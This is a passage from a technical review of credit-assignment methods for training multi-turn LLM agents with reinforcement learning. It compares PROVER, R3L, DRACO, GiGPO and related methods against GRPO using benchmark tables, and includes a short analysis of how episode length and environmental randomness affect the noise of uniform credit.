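PROVER adds credit only in successful episodes, so it too gives the wrong call at turn 3 the same penalty as the rest of its episode. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model identifies the turn where an attempt went wrong, retries from there with written guidance, and is trained only on the text from that turn onwards. *R3L* reports relative improvements of 5 to 52 per cent, but its method also gives successful episodes up to three times the weight and fills half of each group with guided retries. The gains therefore can't be attributed to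 finer credit alone.

### Shuffling the feedback and the credit

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first divides an episode's credit among its actions and then divides each action's credit among its tokens. A small value network, trained on restarts from two points per episode, sets the action credits. A copy of the model that is given the environment's reply then determines which tokens in the action get larger shares.

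One control replaced the reply with text from an unrelated episode. The most heavily credited token's average share of the credit fell from 0.38 to 0.21, close to the 0.17 it received without any reply. This shows that the correct reply determines where the credit falls. The control didn't measure final success, so it doesn't show whether this placement improves the agent.

Two other controls did. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with Qwen2.5-7B. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

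| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| Uniform credit with an added distillation loss | 88.7 | 78.8 | 42.6 |
| Full method | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
| Full method, credits shuffled among actions | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| Full method, tokens shuffled before weighting | 90.3 | 80.7 | 45.6 |

Assigning credit to the right actions clearly helped on ScienceWorld, helped less on ALFWorld and made no difference on WebShop. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from the distillation loss, which trains the model to predict what its hindsight copy would write. That loss supplies new information and works even when credit is uniform.

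### Finer credit or more feedback for coding agents

The largest gain over GRPO on real software issues also depends on new information. Cui and colleagues run the project's tests in a second copy of the repository after each edit. An edit gets credit when it makes a failing test pass and loses credit when it makes a passing one fail. The agent also gets a little credit for opening files that the reference solution changed. Their method reached 63.8 per cent accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2 for GRPO, and cut the average episode from 113.5 turns to 81.8.

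Removing these milestone scores lowered accuracy to 59.4 per cent, so they account for most of the gain. But they also give partial credit to episodes that fail the final check. As with distillation, a comparison with training on the sum of these scores, given as one reward per episode, would isolate the effect of finer credit assignment.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. A judge model grades each finished episode against a list of criteria and cites the steps that met or violated them. One version of the training uses the grade as an ordinary episode-level reward. The other keeps the episode's total credit the same but shifts it towards the steps responsible. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B on the normal and harder test sets, which was 69.4 and 49.7 per cent before training.

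| Source of the reward | Uniform credit: normal, hard | Step credit: normal, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 80.0, 59.9 | not run |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1, 60.5 | 81.9, 59.4 |
| Criteria updated during training | 82.1, 59.3 | 85.3, 61.5 |

Assigning credit to individual steps added 3.2 and 2.2 points when the criteria were updated, but made little difference when they were fixed. This method also used the judge's citations of specific steps, which the version that gave every step the same credit ignored. A single pass-or-fail reward per episode had already produced 10.6 of the 15.9 points gained on the normal test set.

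### Agents trained with one reward per episode

Developers train agents on long tasks without fine-grained credit assignment. *CUA-SWE* (2026) describes agents that write code and then operate the resulting application on screen. The reward depends on whether the final code passes its tests, and every token the model generated in the episode gets the same advantage.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trains a coding agent on the results of compiling its patch and running unit tests, with up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens of context. Each update used 64 attempts at each of 16 problems, and groups this large reduce the noise from uniform credit. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a 30-billion-parameter coding agent with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also replaces the token-by-token probability ratios with one ratio for the whole sequence. GSPO's developers chose this coarser ratio for stability.

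*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports training much larger models, with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. Its method shifts advantage towards the better solutions among those that pass the tests. This improves the comparison between episodes, which is a different problem from finding the decisive turn within an episode.

These reports show that uniform credit can train agents over 200 turns. They don't include matched runs with finer credit, so they don't show whether finer credit would train the agents better or more efficiently.

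### More turns or more randomness

In theory, both increase the noise of uniform credit, and their effects multiply. We can extend the ten-choice example to an agent that makes one even two-way choice per turn. One turn decides the result, the other $n$ turns are idle, and the environment reverses the result of the decisive choice with probability $e$. The noise ratio of uniform credit is then

$$\frac{n+1}{(1-2e)^2} - 1$$

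| Idle turns | Chance of reversal | Uniform credit | Recorded change in value | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 27 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 277 | 1.8 | 0 |

The fourth column assumes a perfect value estimate before and after each recorded reply from the environment. Using the change in value as the credit removes the noise from idle turns but leaves some of the randomness in the environment's replies. PROVER and the action credits of Ma and colleagues both use such changes, so they handle long episodes better than random replies. Removing the remaining randomness would require repeating the action and averaging over the replies.

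Experiments show that finer credit can help even in environments with little randomness. GiGPO and PROVER beat GRPO in simulators whose replies are largely predictable, and Jung and colleagues assume in their derivation that repeating a segment always has the same result.

The evidence that the gain grows with the number of turns is much weaker. Ma and colleagues sorted ALFWorld test games by length and compared their method with an earlier one that gives every action the same credit. The gain rose from 0.4 points in games of at most five actions to 5.6 points in games of 21 or more. But these figures come from one training run and 134 games. The group with the longest games had about 23, so a gain of 5.6 points is roughly one more game won.

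Comparisons between environments don't show a clear relationship between episode length and gain either. PROVER's gain over GRPO with the 4B model was largest on SearchQA, which allows 30 turns, and smaller on ALFWorld, which allows 50. The order was reversed with the 2B model. GiGPO gained almost nothing on coding tasks of about 100 turns, where it could find few matching states. Longer episodes leave more noise to remove, but a method can remove it only if it can estimate the value of individual turns.

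To separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of random replies, researchers would need a simulator that lets them vary each independently. They would need to keep the starting success rate and compute fixed, repeat the training runs, and compare correctly placed credit with the same credit shuffled among the turns. If the advantage of correctly placed credit grew with the number of turns while the replies stayed predictable, this would show that length alone could make finer credit more valuable.
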